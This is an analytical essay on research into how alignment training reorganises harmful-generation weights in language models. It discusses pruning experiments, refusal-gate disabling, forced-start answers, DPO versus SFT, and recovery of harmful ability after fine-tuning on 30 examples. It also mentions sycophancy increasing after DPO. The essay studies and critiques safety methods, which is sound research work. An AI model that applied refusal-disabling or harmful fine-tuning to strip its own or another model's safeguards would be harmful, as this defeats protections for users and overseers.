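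Even so, safety data in pretraining can change a base model internally. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They added refusals and rewritten versions of harmful text from the start, after 20 percent of training, after 60 percent, or not at all. They tested how well a simple classifier reading the model's final layer could tell safe from unsafe web text. The classifier did better the earlier the safety data was introduced, but the improvement was slight unless the data also included tags marking harmful passages.

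The models that got safety data earlier also got more of it, so timing may not be the cause. And the classifier measures how a model represents text it reads, not the weights it uses to write harmful answers. The experiment by Sam and colleagues does support the Qwen explanation's assumption that a developer can build some of alignment's internal effects into a base model.

I think the explanation is plausible but unproven, and the researchers offered it to account for a result that didn't fit. If it is correct, Qwen has no clean base model to compare with, so its results aren't evidence for or against compression. The case for an effect of alignment training would then depend on the smaller Llama, Mistral and Olmo models.

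### How separability changes with size

Orgad and colleagues also drew forced-start curves for aligned Qwen2.5 models of four sizes. At 1.5 billion parameters, they could not separate harmful generation from trivia accuracy. At 7 billion they could, but accuracy fell significantly. The two were most separable at 14 and 32 billion. The researchers suggest that separability emerges with scale.

Most of the improvement comes between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. Within the 0.05 budget, harmfulness falls by 96.3 percent at 14 billion and 94.0 percent at 32 billion, so the larger model is no better. All four models are aligned, so the trend may reflect size as much as alignment training. A larger model might have more capacity to keep its abilities separate, whatever its training. Curves for the four matching base models would show whether the gap between base and aligned models grows with size.

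The trend matters for safety because developers deploy models much larger than these. If the trend continues, large models should be easier to prune selectively. But the researchers warn that the harmful abilities of larger models may share more weights, so a targeted change would be more likely to affect all of them.

### Fewer weights or more separable weights

Orgad and colleagues define "mechanistic compression" as the dependence of harmful generation on "a smaller and more separable set of parameters". This combines two claims, that the set is smaller, as the name suggests, and that it is more separable, and the curves are relevant to only one of them.

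Suppose that harmful answers depend on 1,000 weights in both a base model and its aligned version. Trivia answers also depend on 900 of those weights in the base model, but on only 100 in the aligned model. Pruning can then remove 100 of the weights from the base model and 900 from the aligned model without affecting trivia. The aligned model's curve will bend much more sharply, which makes harmful generation look more "compressed", even though it depends on as many weights as before and pruning removes more of them.

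Neither axis of the plot shows the number of weights removed, so a sharper bend is evidence of less overlap with trivia, not of fewer weights. To show that alignment training reduces the number, the researchers would have to report how many weights they must remove from each model to get the same drop in harmfulness. They list the pruning fractions they chose for the three main aligned models but not the matching figures for base models.

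The abstract listed for ICLR of *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Unified Mechanism* likewise reports "greater compression" in aligned models, but "greater separability" would describe the evidence better. The finding is still interesting because separability determines whether someone can remove harmful generation without ruining the model.

### What else could produce the gap

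The curves measure usefulness only by trivia accuracy, which may make the aligned models look more separable than they are. Pruning damages an aligned model mostly by making it too cautious, as when Llama refuses harmless financial questions, and this barely affects trivia accuracy. A base model has little caution to amplify, so pruning can't damage it as much in this way. If the vertical axis measured helpfulness on harmless but sensitive requests, Llama's aligned model would probably look much less separable.

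Trivia scores may also measure different things in the two kinds of model. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy is 0.50 as a base model and 0.68 after alignment. Post-training is unlikely to have taught it that many new facts, so it probably became better at answering questions directly. A base model's score may then depend partly on a fragile tendency to answer at all. Pruning could disturb that tendency without affecting the model's knowledge, which would make the base model look more entangled than it is.

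The scores are also somewhat noisy. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of an accuracy score is about 1.5 points, so a setting near the limit of the five-point budget can qualify or fail by chance. Taking the best of many settings on the same 100 harmful requests also makes every model look somewhat more separable than it would on new requests. Orgad and colleagues reason that AdvBench is the easy case because the pruning data came from the same collection, so a base model's failure there is convincing. That is fair, but using the same collection probably also exaggerates the aligned models' successes.

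The harmful answers used to score the weights also differed. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers gave them the opening words of each answer, taken from the matching aligned model with its refusal gate switched off, and had them write the rest. If these continuations drifted off the subject, the importance scores would be less accurate and the pruning less precise, which would make the base model look more entangled than it is. This probably isn't the main explanation for Llama, because its unpruned base model scored higher for harmfulness than the aligned one (0.66 against 0.58), so it could clearly continue a harmful answer when given a start.

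The most serious difference is that an aligned model has had more training of every kind. According to the Qwen Team, Qwen2.5 went through supervised fine-tuning on over a million examples, including mathematics, coding, long documents and logical reasoning. Preference training and reinforcement learning followed, and the final stage rewarded truthfulness, helpfulness and conciseness as well as harmlessness. Any of this training might separate harmful answers from trivia. For example, learning to write long, organised responses could do so because harmful answers often have that form and trivia answers rarely do.

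The models compared are also small and no longer new. The Llama, Mistral and Qwen models date from 2024 and Olmo 3 from 2025, and none has more than 32 billion parameters, although Qwen2.5 goes up to 72 billion. Today's leading models are far more capable and have had much more reinforcement learning, so the size of the gap in them is an open question.

A better experiment would compare two models that differ only in their safety training. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) built such a pair in *Who Pays More for Safety?* to study how safety training affects helpfulness in different languages. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B-Base on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions. One copy also received 20,000 safety examples in English, and the other received another 20,000 ordinary instructions.

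Pruning a pair like this would test the compression claim much more directly. If only the copy with safety training became more separable, the safety examples would be the likely cause. A Qwen model may be a poor first choice, though, because a base model that is already highly separable has little room to become more so.

Yoon and colleagues point out that matched pairs are rare because training them is expensive and most developers keep their safety data private. Olmo 3's data are public, so another group could repeat the fine-tuning with ordinary instructions in place of the safety examples, then compare the curves.

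## Separating internal change from stronger refusal

Pruning can lower a model's harmfulness score by damaging its ability to write harmful text or by making it refuse more often. The StrongREJECT score doesn't distinguish between the two, because refusals and useless answers both score near zero. Suppose forcing the start of the model's answer produces harmful answers to 60 of 100 requests, and pruning cuts that to 10. The 50 answers that are no longer harmful might be refusals, gibberish or a mix, and the average score would be about the same in each case.

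If they are all refusals, the gate hypothesis survives, because pruning may only have made the gate stricter.

### Refusals rise after pruning

Pruning clearly does strengthen refusal somewhat. With a utility budget of 0.10 (ten points of trivia accuracy), the keyword search of forced-start answers found more refusals and warnings after pruning in all seven aligned checkpoints. The increase ranged from one percentage point in Qwen2.5-32B to 50 points in Olmo 3 after SFT.

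The correlation of 0.656 between the rise in refusals and the fall in harmfulness fits this picture. In a straight-line fit, the rise in refusals accounts for about 43 percent of the variation in the fall in harmfulness. That figure is hard to interpret because a refusal scores near zero for harmfulness by definition, so the two quantities partly measure the same thing. Models that already refused or warned in 87 percent of their answers also had little room for that rate to rise, and the keyword search counts answers that give a warning and then comply.

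### The refusal-disabled test

A better approach is to prune the model and also switch off its refusal gate. If pruning only strengthened the gate, harmful answers should then return to about the level of an unpruned model with its gate off.

Orgad and colleagues ran this test on their aligned models and added a forced start. They measured trivia accuracy before disabling refusal, so the budget covers only the accuracy lost by removing the harmful-response weights. With refusal disabled and nothing else removed, all seven checkpoints scored between 0.60 and 0.79 for harmfulness. Their percentages are therefore easier to compare than those from the forced-start test, where the aligned Qwen models began with very low scores.

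The table gives the largest fall in harmfulness within the 0.10 budget.

| Aligned model | Refusals or warnings, before → after pruning | Fall with forced start only | Fall with refusal disabled too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% → 60% | 94.9% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87% → 99% | 96.3% | 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 87% → 88% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% → 82% | 90.4% | 39.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 46% → 96% | 82.4% | 38.5% |
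| Olmo 3 7B after DPO | 79% → 99% | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B after RL | 87% → 98% | 99.1% | 95.6% |

In five of the checkpoints, disabling refusal makes almost no difference to how well pruning works. In Mistral and in Olmo 3 after SFT, it removes more than half of the effect. Refusals also rose most in those two, so pruning probably worked on them in the forced-start test mostly by making them refuse.

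This helps with a puzzle from the forced-start comparison, where Mistral gained about as much separability over its base model as Llama did, despite having had no explicit safety training. With refusal disabled, Llama's score falls to about 0.03, but Mistral's falls only to 0.40.

The ranking doesn't depend on letting pruning lower accuracy by as much as ten points. With a limit of five points, the falls are 82.3 percent for Llama, 83.1 percent for Olmo 3 after DPO and 72.8 percent after RL, against 38.5 percent for Olmo 3 after SFT and 12.2 percent for Mistral. Ten points is a lot for Olmo 3, which answers only about 44 percent of the trivia questions correctly before pruning. But the comparison between its three aligned checkpoints is fair because they have nearly the same accuracy.

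The percentages are probably too high, because they come from AdvBench, where pruning works better than on HEx-PHI. Orgad and colleagues give no HEx-PHI results for Mistral or the Olmo 3 checkpoints, so the contrast between those models is based on AdvBench alone.

### Is the gate really off?

The test relies on the gate staying off after the harmful-response weights are removed, and there is some reason to doubt that it does. With refusal disabled but no forced start, the unpruned Llama still refused 11 percent of harmful requests, and the unpruned Qwen2.5-14B refused 19 percent. Some of the harmful-response weights also seem to suppress refusal, so removing them could partly restore it.

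The examples in Orgad and colleagues' paper suggest that this may happen in Llama. One answer from the pruned model is a fragment about a topic that isn't safe or legal, and another keeps repeating a garbled statement about not providing the information. Both read like broken refusals. The two Qwen examples contain only a repeated letter, with no sign of a refusal.

Orgad and colleagues write that the fully aligned models produce far fewer harmful responses "without explicitly refusing", but they don't report refusal rates for the pruned models in this test. Those rates would be easy to add, and if they are low, stronger refusal can't explain much of the remaining effect. For now, the test makes a purely gate-based explanation unlikely, more so for Qwen than for Llama.

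### Following Olmo 3 through training

The most useful evidence about when the change happens comes from the Olmo 3 checkpoints.

In the forced-start test, pruning within the 0.10 budget lowers harmfulness by 47.1 percent in the checkpoint from the first stage of pretraining. The reduction is 54.7 percent in the next checkpoint, which was trained on a smaller selection of data, and 77.6 percent in the third, which was trained to handle long documents. At the tighter budget of 0.05, the third checkpoint is also the first in which pruning increases refusals.

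SFT increases the reduction in harmfulness from pruning to 82.4 percent, but the reduction is only 38.5 percent when refusal is disabled. After DPO, pruning lowers harmfulness by 94.1 percent even with refusal disabled. This reduction is almost unchanged after RL, at 95.6 percent, which is consistent with the absence of safety prompts from Olmo 3's RL data.

Orgad and colleagues propose that the separation develops in two stages. Alignment training first installs a refusal gate, which pruning can strengthen. Further alignment training, "possibly the DPO process", then reorganises the weights so that pruning can impair harmful generation itself. They infer that this deeper change requires longer optimisation, not just exposure to safety data. They say it would take a more controlled setting to determine whether DPO in particular causes the change.

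The difference between SFT and DPO is too large to be noise. With refusal disabled, pruning leaves the SFT checkpoint with a harmfulness score of about 0.37 and the DPO checkpoint with about 0.04. Even when pruning is allowed to lower the SFT checkpoint's accuracy by 20 points, nearly half its total, it reduces harmfulness by only 55.1 percent.

The first stage of the account has less support. Orgad and colleagues write that separability after pretraining and SFT mostly comes from refusal, but they did not run the refusal-disabled test on any pretraining checkpoint. The fall of 38.5 percent after SFT is also well above zero, and without a base-model figure we can't tell whether SFT increased, reduced or didn't affect its size.

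The test should be possible on base models. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports that base models already contain working refusal circuits, which change gradually when a Llama base model goes through safety SFT. A base model would therefore have a refusal gate to switch off, although it may be harder to isolate.

The step labelled SFT also contains two rounds of training, and nobody has pruned the version in between. Ettinger and colleagues first fine-tuned the long-document checkpoint on written-out reasoning, then trained the direct-answer model from that version because this improved the results.

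### What DPO does that imitation does not

The DPO loss suggests a reason why this stage might matter. For a prompt x with a chosen answer c and a rejected answer r, it is

L = −log σ(m), where m = β log[π(c | x) / π₀(c | x)] − β log[π(r | x) / π₀(r | x)].

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability from the reference model, a frozen copy made before DPO. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β sets how much weight the formula gives to changes from the reference model. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) gives the same formula with an extra constant factor, which doesn't change where the minimum is.

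At the start of training the two models are identical, so m is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose β is 1 and training halves the probability of the rejected answer while leaving the chosen one unchanged. Then m rises to log 2, σ(m) is two thirds, and the loss drops to about 0.41. The loss drops only because the model has become less likely to write the rejected answer, and the SFT loss on the chosen answer would stay the same.

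This difference matters because a model writes one token at a time. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, each predicted from the request and the tokens before it:

log π(r | x) = Σ log π(rₜ | x, r₁ … rₜ₋₁).

SFT on refusals trains the model to produce the whole refusal, but the training examples never include the middle of a harmful answer. It therefore has little direct effect on what the model writes once such an answer has begun. If the rejected answer in a DPO pair is harmful, the loss covers all of its tokens, including those deep inside the answer, where a forced start puts the model.

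There is also a direct link to the importance score. Write L_c and L_r for −log π of the chosen and the rejected answer. The gradient of the DPO loss for a weight W is

∂L/∂W = β σ(−m) × [∂L_c/∂W − ∂L_r/∂W].

Training moves each weight against this gradient, so the rejected-answer term pushes W in the direction of ∂L_r/∂W. A harmful-response weight has a negative importance score, W × ∂L_r/∂W, so W and ∂L_r/∂W have opposite signs. The term therefore pushes exactly these weights towards zero. In the earlier toy example, weight A has a value of 0.5 and a gradient of −0.8, so this term would shrink it. Training the model to imitate a refusal uses only L_c, so it has no such term.

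So DPO plausibly acts on harmful-response weights in a way that SFT on refusals does not, but this hypothesis is incomplete. If DPO simply shrank these weights, harmful answers should become weaker once refusal is disabled. Yet with refusal disabled and before any pruning, Olmo 3's harmfulness score was 0.60 after SFT and 0.64 after DPO. The ability to produce harmful answers was intact, and only its separability had changed. Orgad and colleagues also cite earlier work in which DPO bypassed toxicity learned in pretraining rather than erasing it.

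One possible explanation is that training on the chosen answers preserves the weights needed for ordinary writing, so DPO can suppress harmful text only through weights that ordinary writing hardly uses. Over many updates, those weights might come to control whether the model gives harmful answers. But DPO might instead weaken these specialised weights and leave harmful answers more dependent on the shared ones, which would make harmful behaviour harder to remove by pruning. The loss function alone doesn't show which outcome is more likely.

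### Evidence on the DPO hypothesis

Other Olmo 3 results fit the idea that DPO affects the middle of an answer. In the forced-start test without pruning, the model's harmfulness score was 0.59 after SFT and 0.28 after DPO, although its ordinary safety score hardly changed. DPO evidently made the model better at backing out of a harmful answer after starting one. The harmfulness score rose to 0.45 after RL, but the separability remained.

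Two other papers are consistent with this. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) argues that refusal training doesn't directly remove harmful knowledge, and adds a loss that lowers the probability of harmful answers relative to a reference model. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) compares methods for making a misaligned model safe again. It concludes that imitation-based methods tend to overfit to the surface wording of the training answers, while DPO's comparison of two answers restores safety across more varied prompts. Both papers study behaviour and knowledge but don't measure separability.

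DPO can also minimize its loss without removing harmful behavior. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) gives an example with three possible answers. A model that assigns a probability of 0.2 to the chosen answer, 0 to the rejected one and 0.8 to a third can have a DPO loss of zero. SFT loss would reach zero only if the chosen answer had a probability of 1. In safety training, the third answer could in principle be another harmful one.

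*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a similar case in a one-billion-parameter Portuguese-language model. In one DPO run, the model learned to rank the training pairs perfectly, but its written answers did not change, even on the prompts it had trained on. The training set was small and the model had a strong tendency to comply, so this is weak evidence about Olmo 3. But it shows that DPO doesn't reliably change harmful compliance, let alone the internal organisation behind it.

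A more serious problem is that Olmo 3's rejected answers may not be harmful. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) divides the roughly 260,000 pairs into three parts. In 125,000 of them, the rejected answer comes from a much smaller model than the chosen one. In another 125,000, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of models, and Ettinger and colleagues used the worst as the rejected answer. The last 10,000 are multi-turn conversations.

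Given a harmful request, the small model might comply where the large one refuses, or both might refuse, one more clumsily than the other. The judge could rate either a harmful answer or an unhelpful refusal as the worst. Because the data are public, someone could count how many pairs on safety prompts reject a harmful answer in favour of a refusal, without training anything. If there are very few, the hypothesis is doubtful.

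The rest of the DPO data could have caused the change instead. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers* reports that Olmo 3 became more than twice as likely to agree sycophantically with users after DPO, although the preference data did not target that behaviour. DPO might also change how separable harmful answers are as a side effect.

The model also became much more capable at this stage. According to Ettinger and colleagues, its score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 65.1 to 79.6, and its score on a set of hard reasoning tasks rose from 51.0 to 69.3. Separability increases with model size, so it may also increase with capability. RL partly tests this, because it raised the mathematics score further, to 87.3, without making harmful generation clearly more separable. But separability had little room left to increase after DPO, at least within the larger budget.

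### Lost ability or local damage

Even if refusal explains little of the effect, a low score doesn't prove that the model has lost the ability to write harmful text. With refusal disabled, the pruned models often produce incoherent or repetitive output. Pruning weights that are very active on harmful requests might disrupt how the model processes those requests while leaving most of the ability intact but unreachable.

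*Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) raises a similar concern about pruning models to make them smaller. Heavy pruning lowered toxicity scores, but the researchers warn that this may reflect worse language rather than better safety.

In the study by Orgad and colleagues, any such damage is at least confined to certain subjects. An automatic judge rated the coherence of Llama's trivia answers at 0.94 both before and after pruning, while the rating for Qwen2.5-14B fell from 0.94 to 0.93. A little harmful fine-tuning also restores much of the lost ability, which suggests that pruning blocks an ability the model still mostly has.

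The pruned model would get the same StrongREJECT score whether it had lost the ability to write harmful answers or had kept much of it but made early mistakes that built up into loops. Researchers could distinguish these cases with little compute by showing the pruned model a harmful answer written by the original model and measuring how well it predicts each next token. If it has lost the ability, its predictions should be poor throughout. If they remain good for most tokens, it has kept much of the ability.

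Llama refused most of the harmless financial questions after pruning, which shows how strongly the deletion can act through the gate. Orgad and colleagues modeled these questions on a few examples picked from HEx-PHI's financial category, so they are similar to what the model has learned to decline.

The refusals may arise because the deleted weights are tied to topics the model refuses, as Orgad and colleagues argue, or because the model has become more cautious in general, which shows up first on sensitive subjects. Running the same questions with refusal disabled, a test Orgad and colleagues do not report, would help tell the two apart. Fluent answers would mean that refusal was the only obstacle. Broken answers would mean that the deleted weights also help the model write about legitimate finance, which would weaken the claim that pruning targets harmful responses in particular.

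### An experiment that could identify the cause

Olmo 3's checkpoints differ in training method, amount of training, safety data and general ability all at once. A controlled experiment would vary the method, amount of training and safety data separately, and check general ability.

An experiment could start from one base model that is not very separable and train it by SFT on ordinary instructions only. Four copies would then get a second round of training on the same number of prompts. Two would train by SFT on the chosen answers, and two by DPO on the same chosen answers paired with rejected ones. For each method, one copy's data would include harmful requests, with a refusal as the chosen answer and a harmful response as the rejected one. The other copy would get ordinary prompts in their place.

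The possible causes predict different results in the refusal-disabled test:

| Second round of training | Rejecting harmful answers is the cause | Any safety training is enough | Any DPO is enough | More training of any kind is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, ordinary data | No gain | No gain | No gain | Gain |
| SFT, with safety data | No gain | Gain | No gain | Gain |
| DPO, ordinary data | No gain | No gain | Gain | Gain |
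| DPO, with safety data | Gain | Gain | Gain | Gain |

A copy shows a "gain" if pruning removes more harmful ability from it than from the starting model, for the same loss of accuracy. The results could be mixed. The two-stage account might also require safety SFT before DPO, and testing that would take another copy. Equal numbers of prompts don't guarantee equal changes to the weights, since DPO usually uses much smaller updates than SFT. Training each copy for several lengths of time would help with that.

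*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) shows why the DPO run on ordinary data is needed. The study fine-tuned reward models, which score answers rather than write them, on harmful preferences and found that the angles between the models' internal activations narrowed. It also calls this compression, though it is a different quantity from separability. Models trained on control data compressed just as much but did not come to prefer harmful answers. Without the control, it would have been natural to attribute the compression to the harmful content.

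The researchers would need to plot pruning curves for the base model, the starting model and all four copies, with refusal disabled in each. They should use requests from a dataset not used to score the weights, and report how often each model still refuses. Several training runs with different random seeds would show how much the curves vary by chance.

None of this requires a large laboratory. *WildTrace* (2026) repeated all three of Olmo 3's post-training stages to study training-data detection, and ran the DPO stage on eight GPUs. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) applied Olmo 3's SFT and DPO procedure to other base models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers* trained the SFT checkpoint separately on each of the two large parts of the DPO data. Pruning models like these would be a useful first step.

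As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run the full comparison. The closest is *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, in which Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: SFT, SFT with written reasoning about safety, and ORPO, a preference method that combines imitation with a penalty on the rejected answer.

ORPO made the models much safer than plain SFT did. On one set of harmful prompts, many of them disguised, Llama gave unsafe answers 34.3 percent of the time after SFT and 1.2 percent after ORPO. For Gemma, the rates were 31.0 and 0.0 percent. The training method also changed which components most affected refusal. In Llama after SFT, a single attention head had the largest effect, and it worked against refusal. After ORPO, the influence was spread over many multi-layer perceptrons.

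This is good evidence that preference training can change a model internally in ways that imitation doesn't. However, Nguyen and colleagues studied the components behind refusal, not the weights behind harmful answers, and had no run without safety data. Some of the difference between the methods may also come from the data, since the SFT runs used 16,000 harmless and 4,000 safety prompts, while ORPO used 11,179 preference pairs built from a larger set of safety prompts.

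*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) comes closer in its training data. It compares versions of a small Olmo 2 model that did or did not see safety text near the end of pretraining and then went through identical SFT and DPO. It measured refusals and general abilities but did not test the effect of removing weights. Pruning these models might not reveal much, because they have only about a billion parameters, and Orgad and colleagues found no separability in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion. The same design with a 7B model would be much more informative.

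## Producing, refusing, explaining and detecting harm

When someone asks a model for malware, the model might write it or refuse. Given a different prompt, it might explain why malware is dangerous or classify a request for it as harmful. All four responses draw on some knowledge of what malware is. Pruning should damage all four abilities if it destroys this knowledge, but spare the other three if it disrupts only the writing of malware.

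### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists face the same problem when they study brain damage. If damage to one area takes away a patient's ability X but leaves ability Y intact, they call it a single dissociation. A well-known patient, D.F., could not turn a card to match the angle of a slot, but turned it correctly when told to post it through the slot like a letter. This suggested that judging an angle and using it to guide the hand are different abilities.

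A single dissociation is weak evidence, because X may just be harder than Y, so almost any damage would affect X first. A double dissociation also needs the reverse case, in which different damage makes a patient lose Y but keep X. Difficulty can't explain both patterns. Even then, the two abilities may overlap a great deal, as long as each also needs something the other doesn't.

Orgad and colleagues ran B-TAP separately for writing harmful answers, refusing, explaining and detecting harm, each time scoring weights on the model's own responses to AdvBench requests. To test explanation, they asked the model why a request was harmful and had another language model rate the answer from 1 to 5. To test detection, they asked the model whether a request was harmful, yes or no, and included harmless counterparts to catch false alarms.

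### Removing the harmful-response weights

The first four rows below come from tests in which the researchers supplied the opening words of the answer. The last three rows show how often the models refused when the researchers didn't supply those words.

| After removing harmful-response weights | Llama-3.1-8B, before → after | Qwen2.5-14B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT score | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
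| Explanation quality (1 to 5) | 4.6 → 4.18 | 5.0 → 3.9 |
| Harmful requests called harmful | 0.99 → 1.00 | 0.99 → 0.90 |
| Harmless requests called harmful | 0.02 → 0.32 | 0.00 → 0.08 |
| Refusals of harmful requests | 0.85 → 0.99 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Refusals to explain | 0.50 → 1.00 | 0.01 → 0.99 |
| Refusals to classify | 0.02 → 0.18 | 0.00 → 0.91 |

Llama showed a clear single dissociation, losing more than 90% of its harmfulness score but only about 10% of its explanation score. Qwen's explanations got noticeably worse but were still far from useless.

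After pruning, Llama identified harmful requests almost perfectly, but it also called almost a third of the harmless requests harmful. The average of its accuracies on the two kinds of request fell from 0.985 to 0.84. A model that called every request harmful would get 0.5. So the pruned Llama can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but it is now too prone to flag harmless ones, much as it was with ordinary financial questions.

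The last rows matter more in practice. Unless the researchers started the answer for them, both pruned models refused to explain almost every time, and Qwen mostly refused even to classify. Orgad and colleagues interpret this as the refusal gate acting as a fallback, with the abilities still present. The forced-start results support that reading. But the pruned models as they are would be nearly unusable for someone who wanted a content moderator that understands harm and can't produce it.

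### Removing the other weights

The reverse test works well for refusal, which the researchers disabled in two ways, one of them the older method by Wei and colleagues. Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 0.85 to 0.11 with the older method and 0.06 with the newer one, and Qwen's fell from 1.00 to 0.19 and 0.04. Both models then wrote harmful answers fluently, with StrongREJECT scores between 0.64 and 0.78. This is a double dissociation, since the models can lose either refusal or harmful writing and keep the other.

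The models' understanding of harm held up much less well after refusal was removed. Llama's explanation score dropped to 3.8 with the older method and 3.0 with the newer one, and Qwen's dropped to 2.4 and 3.7. With the older method, the models made opposite errors in detection. Llama called 63 percent of harmless requests harmful, while Qwen recognised only 18 percent of harmful ones. Some of Qwen's explanations were fluent but made no sense. It objected to a request about pirated software because the phrase might refer to pirate-themed games, and to a request for a message encouraging self-harm because of a supposed typo.

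In these models, refusing seems to share more with understanding harm than writing harmful content does, which doesn't fit the idea that refusal is just a switch in front of everything else. The two methods deleted almost entirely different weights (in Llama, the overlap was 0.02 percent), yet both disabled refusal. Pruning can find a set of weights that an ability needs, but there may be several such sets.

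The reverse test mostly fails for explanation. Removing Llama's explanation weights lowered its explanation score from 4.6 to 1.2, but also made its harmful answers incoherent, with a score of 0.03. Its trivia answers stayed coherent, so the damage was specific to harmful subjects but not to explaining. Removing Qwen's explanation weights lowered its explanation quality score to 3.7 and raised its forced-start harmfulness score from 0.17 to 0.51. This is not a clear double dissociation, because removing Qwen's harmful-response weights reduced explanation quality about as much, to 3.9, although removing the explanation weights did more damage to the explanations' coherence.

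The evidence is least convincing for detection. Orgad and colleagues couldn't isolate it in Llama, because detection, trivia accuracy and coherence declined together as they pruned more detection weights. They therefore left Llama's detection pruning out of the comparison.

In Qwen they could, but the pruned model answered "no" to every request, harmful or not. B-TAP may have found weights for saying "yes" rather than weights for recognising harm, because the requests used to score the weights were harmful and the answers were presumably nearly all "yes". Qwen's average on the six reading and reasoning tests, which include yes-or-no questions, also fell from 0.66 to 0.51.

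The four sets of weights barely overlap. Every pairwise Jaccard index is below 0.033, which means that two sets of equal size share at most about 6 weights in 100. The selection rules prevent any weight from being in both the harmful-writing set and the set from the newer refusal method, so the lack of overlap between those two isn't a finding. Two abilities can still be linked when their weights barely overlap. Llama's explanation weights are nearly all different from its harmful-response weights, but removing them still wrecked its harmful answers. The researchers suggest that such weights may affect other abilities indirectly.

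Orgad and colleagues describe the result as a modular organisation. The evidence supports separate weights for writing harmful answers and refusing harmful requests. It supports only a weaker, one-way claim about writing and explaining, which is that a model can lose most of its ability to write harmful answers while keeping much of its ability to explain the harm.

### A tiny set spread through many layers

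If refusal is a gate, the computation may pass through it at one point, so removing the refusal weights from a few neighbouring layers should be enough to disable it. Orgad and colleagues tested this prediction for both refusing and writing. They removed the weights they had already found, but only within a run of consecutive layers, and checked whether the effect came within 0.05 of removing them from every layer. They first tested each half of the model. If one half was enough, they kept dividing and trimming it. If neither was, they tried every other run of half the model's length. They decided in advance to count a run as a gate only if it covered at most a quarter of the layers.

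The search narrowed refusal to five to seven blocks, or 11 to 16 percent of each model, but found no comparable set of blocks for harmful writing. The scores below are for harmful answers with refusal disabled and the start of each answer forced, so lower scores mean more damage to the model's writing.

| Model | Blocks in model | Blocks sufficient for refusal | Writing: pruned everywhere | First half only | Second half only | Best run of half the blocks |
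|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 5 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 6 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 7 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Llama's effect comes almost entirely from its first half. Pruning that half missed the cutoff by only 0.01, while pruning the second half did not change the score from the unpruned model's. But pruning any run of eight blocks inside the best half-length run never got the score below 0.61, so the relevant weights are not bunched together there either.

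In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, by contrast, pruning both halves works well but pruning either one alone has almost no effect. Perhaps the early and late weights can substitute for each other. Or the most important weights may lie on either side of the midpoint, since pruning a stretch across the middle had a much larger effect than pruning either half.

The weights responsible for harmful writing are sparse but not localised, meaning that there are few of them but they are not close together. This is possible because the model is so large. Llama has at most about 80,000 harmful-response weights. Spread evenly over 32 blocks, that would be 2,500 in each, out of more than 200 million. Each block has seven large matrices, so removing these weights would take a few hundred entries from a typical matrix, which has millions.

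The contrast with refusal may partly be an artefact of the method. The refusal search used the older method, which removes roughly 2,600 times as many weights as the newer one. Pruning five blocks' worth of refusal weights, about a sixth of that set, would probably still remove hundreds of times as many weights as the whole harmful-response set contains. Repeating the search with the smaller refusal set would make the comparison much fairer. The search also covered only consecutive blocks, so it could have missed a few important blocks that are far apart.

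Still, the result counts against interpreting the main experiment as pruning a single step that every harmful answer must pass through. If such a step existed in one place, removing the weights around it should have been enough.

### Relearning from 30 examples

Explaining why malware is dangerous doesn't require knowing how to write it, so the explanation test can't show whether a pruned model still has that technical knowledge. To test for that knowledge, the researchers trained the pruned models on 30 harmful requests with harmful answers, then tested them on the HEx-PHI requests.

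Harmful answers largely returned after training on thirty examples, which are far too few to teach a model the facts it needs for requests about subjects as varied as malware and privacy violations. Most of that knowledge must have survived the pruning, and the training must have given the model a way to use it again. The deleted weights therefore seem to help the model access the knowledge more than they store it.

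However, the recovery was incomplete, and the StrongREJECT score does not capture all of the shortfall. Orgad and colleagues therefore asked another language model to rate, from 1 to 10, how useful each answer would be to a malicious person, ignoring the opening words they had supplied. Unpruned models given the same training had a median rating of 9. The pruned models gave many more answers rated 1 to 4. These often kept the form of a harmful answer, such as a numbered list on the right subject, but contained vague or absurd steps, or stopped before giving any usable information.

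One request was for a poem praising the genocide of the Second World War. The unpruned model complied and scored 0.36 on StrongREJECT, while the pruned model condemned the genocide and scored 0.47.

The missing substance could mean that pruning did destroy some knowledge, or that 30 examples are enough to relearn the format of a harmful answer but not to rebuild all the connections to its content. Training on progressively more examples from a few subjects, then testing on others, would help distinguish these explanations. If the gap on the untrained subjects closed, that would show the knowledge had survived pruning.

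Orgad and colleagues relate their findings to the distinction in philosophy and psychology between knowing how to do something and knowing facts about it. The parallel is loose, because a model does everything, including explaining, by writing text. Still, deleting what a model uses to produce harmful text is different from deleting its knowledge, and a little training can undo much of the deletion.

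### Harmfulness and refusal in the activations

Pruning acts on weights, which stay the same whatever the model reads. Other researchers have reached a similar conclusion by studying activations, the numbers that a model computes afresh for each piece of text. At each layer and token, these numbers form a long vector. If harmful and harmless requests produce different vectors on average, the difference between the two averages defines a harmfulness direction:

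v = average activation (harmful requests) − average activation (harmless requests).

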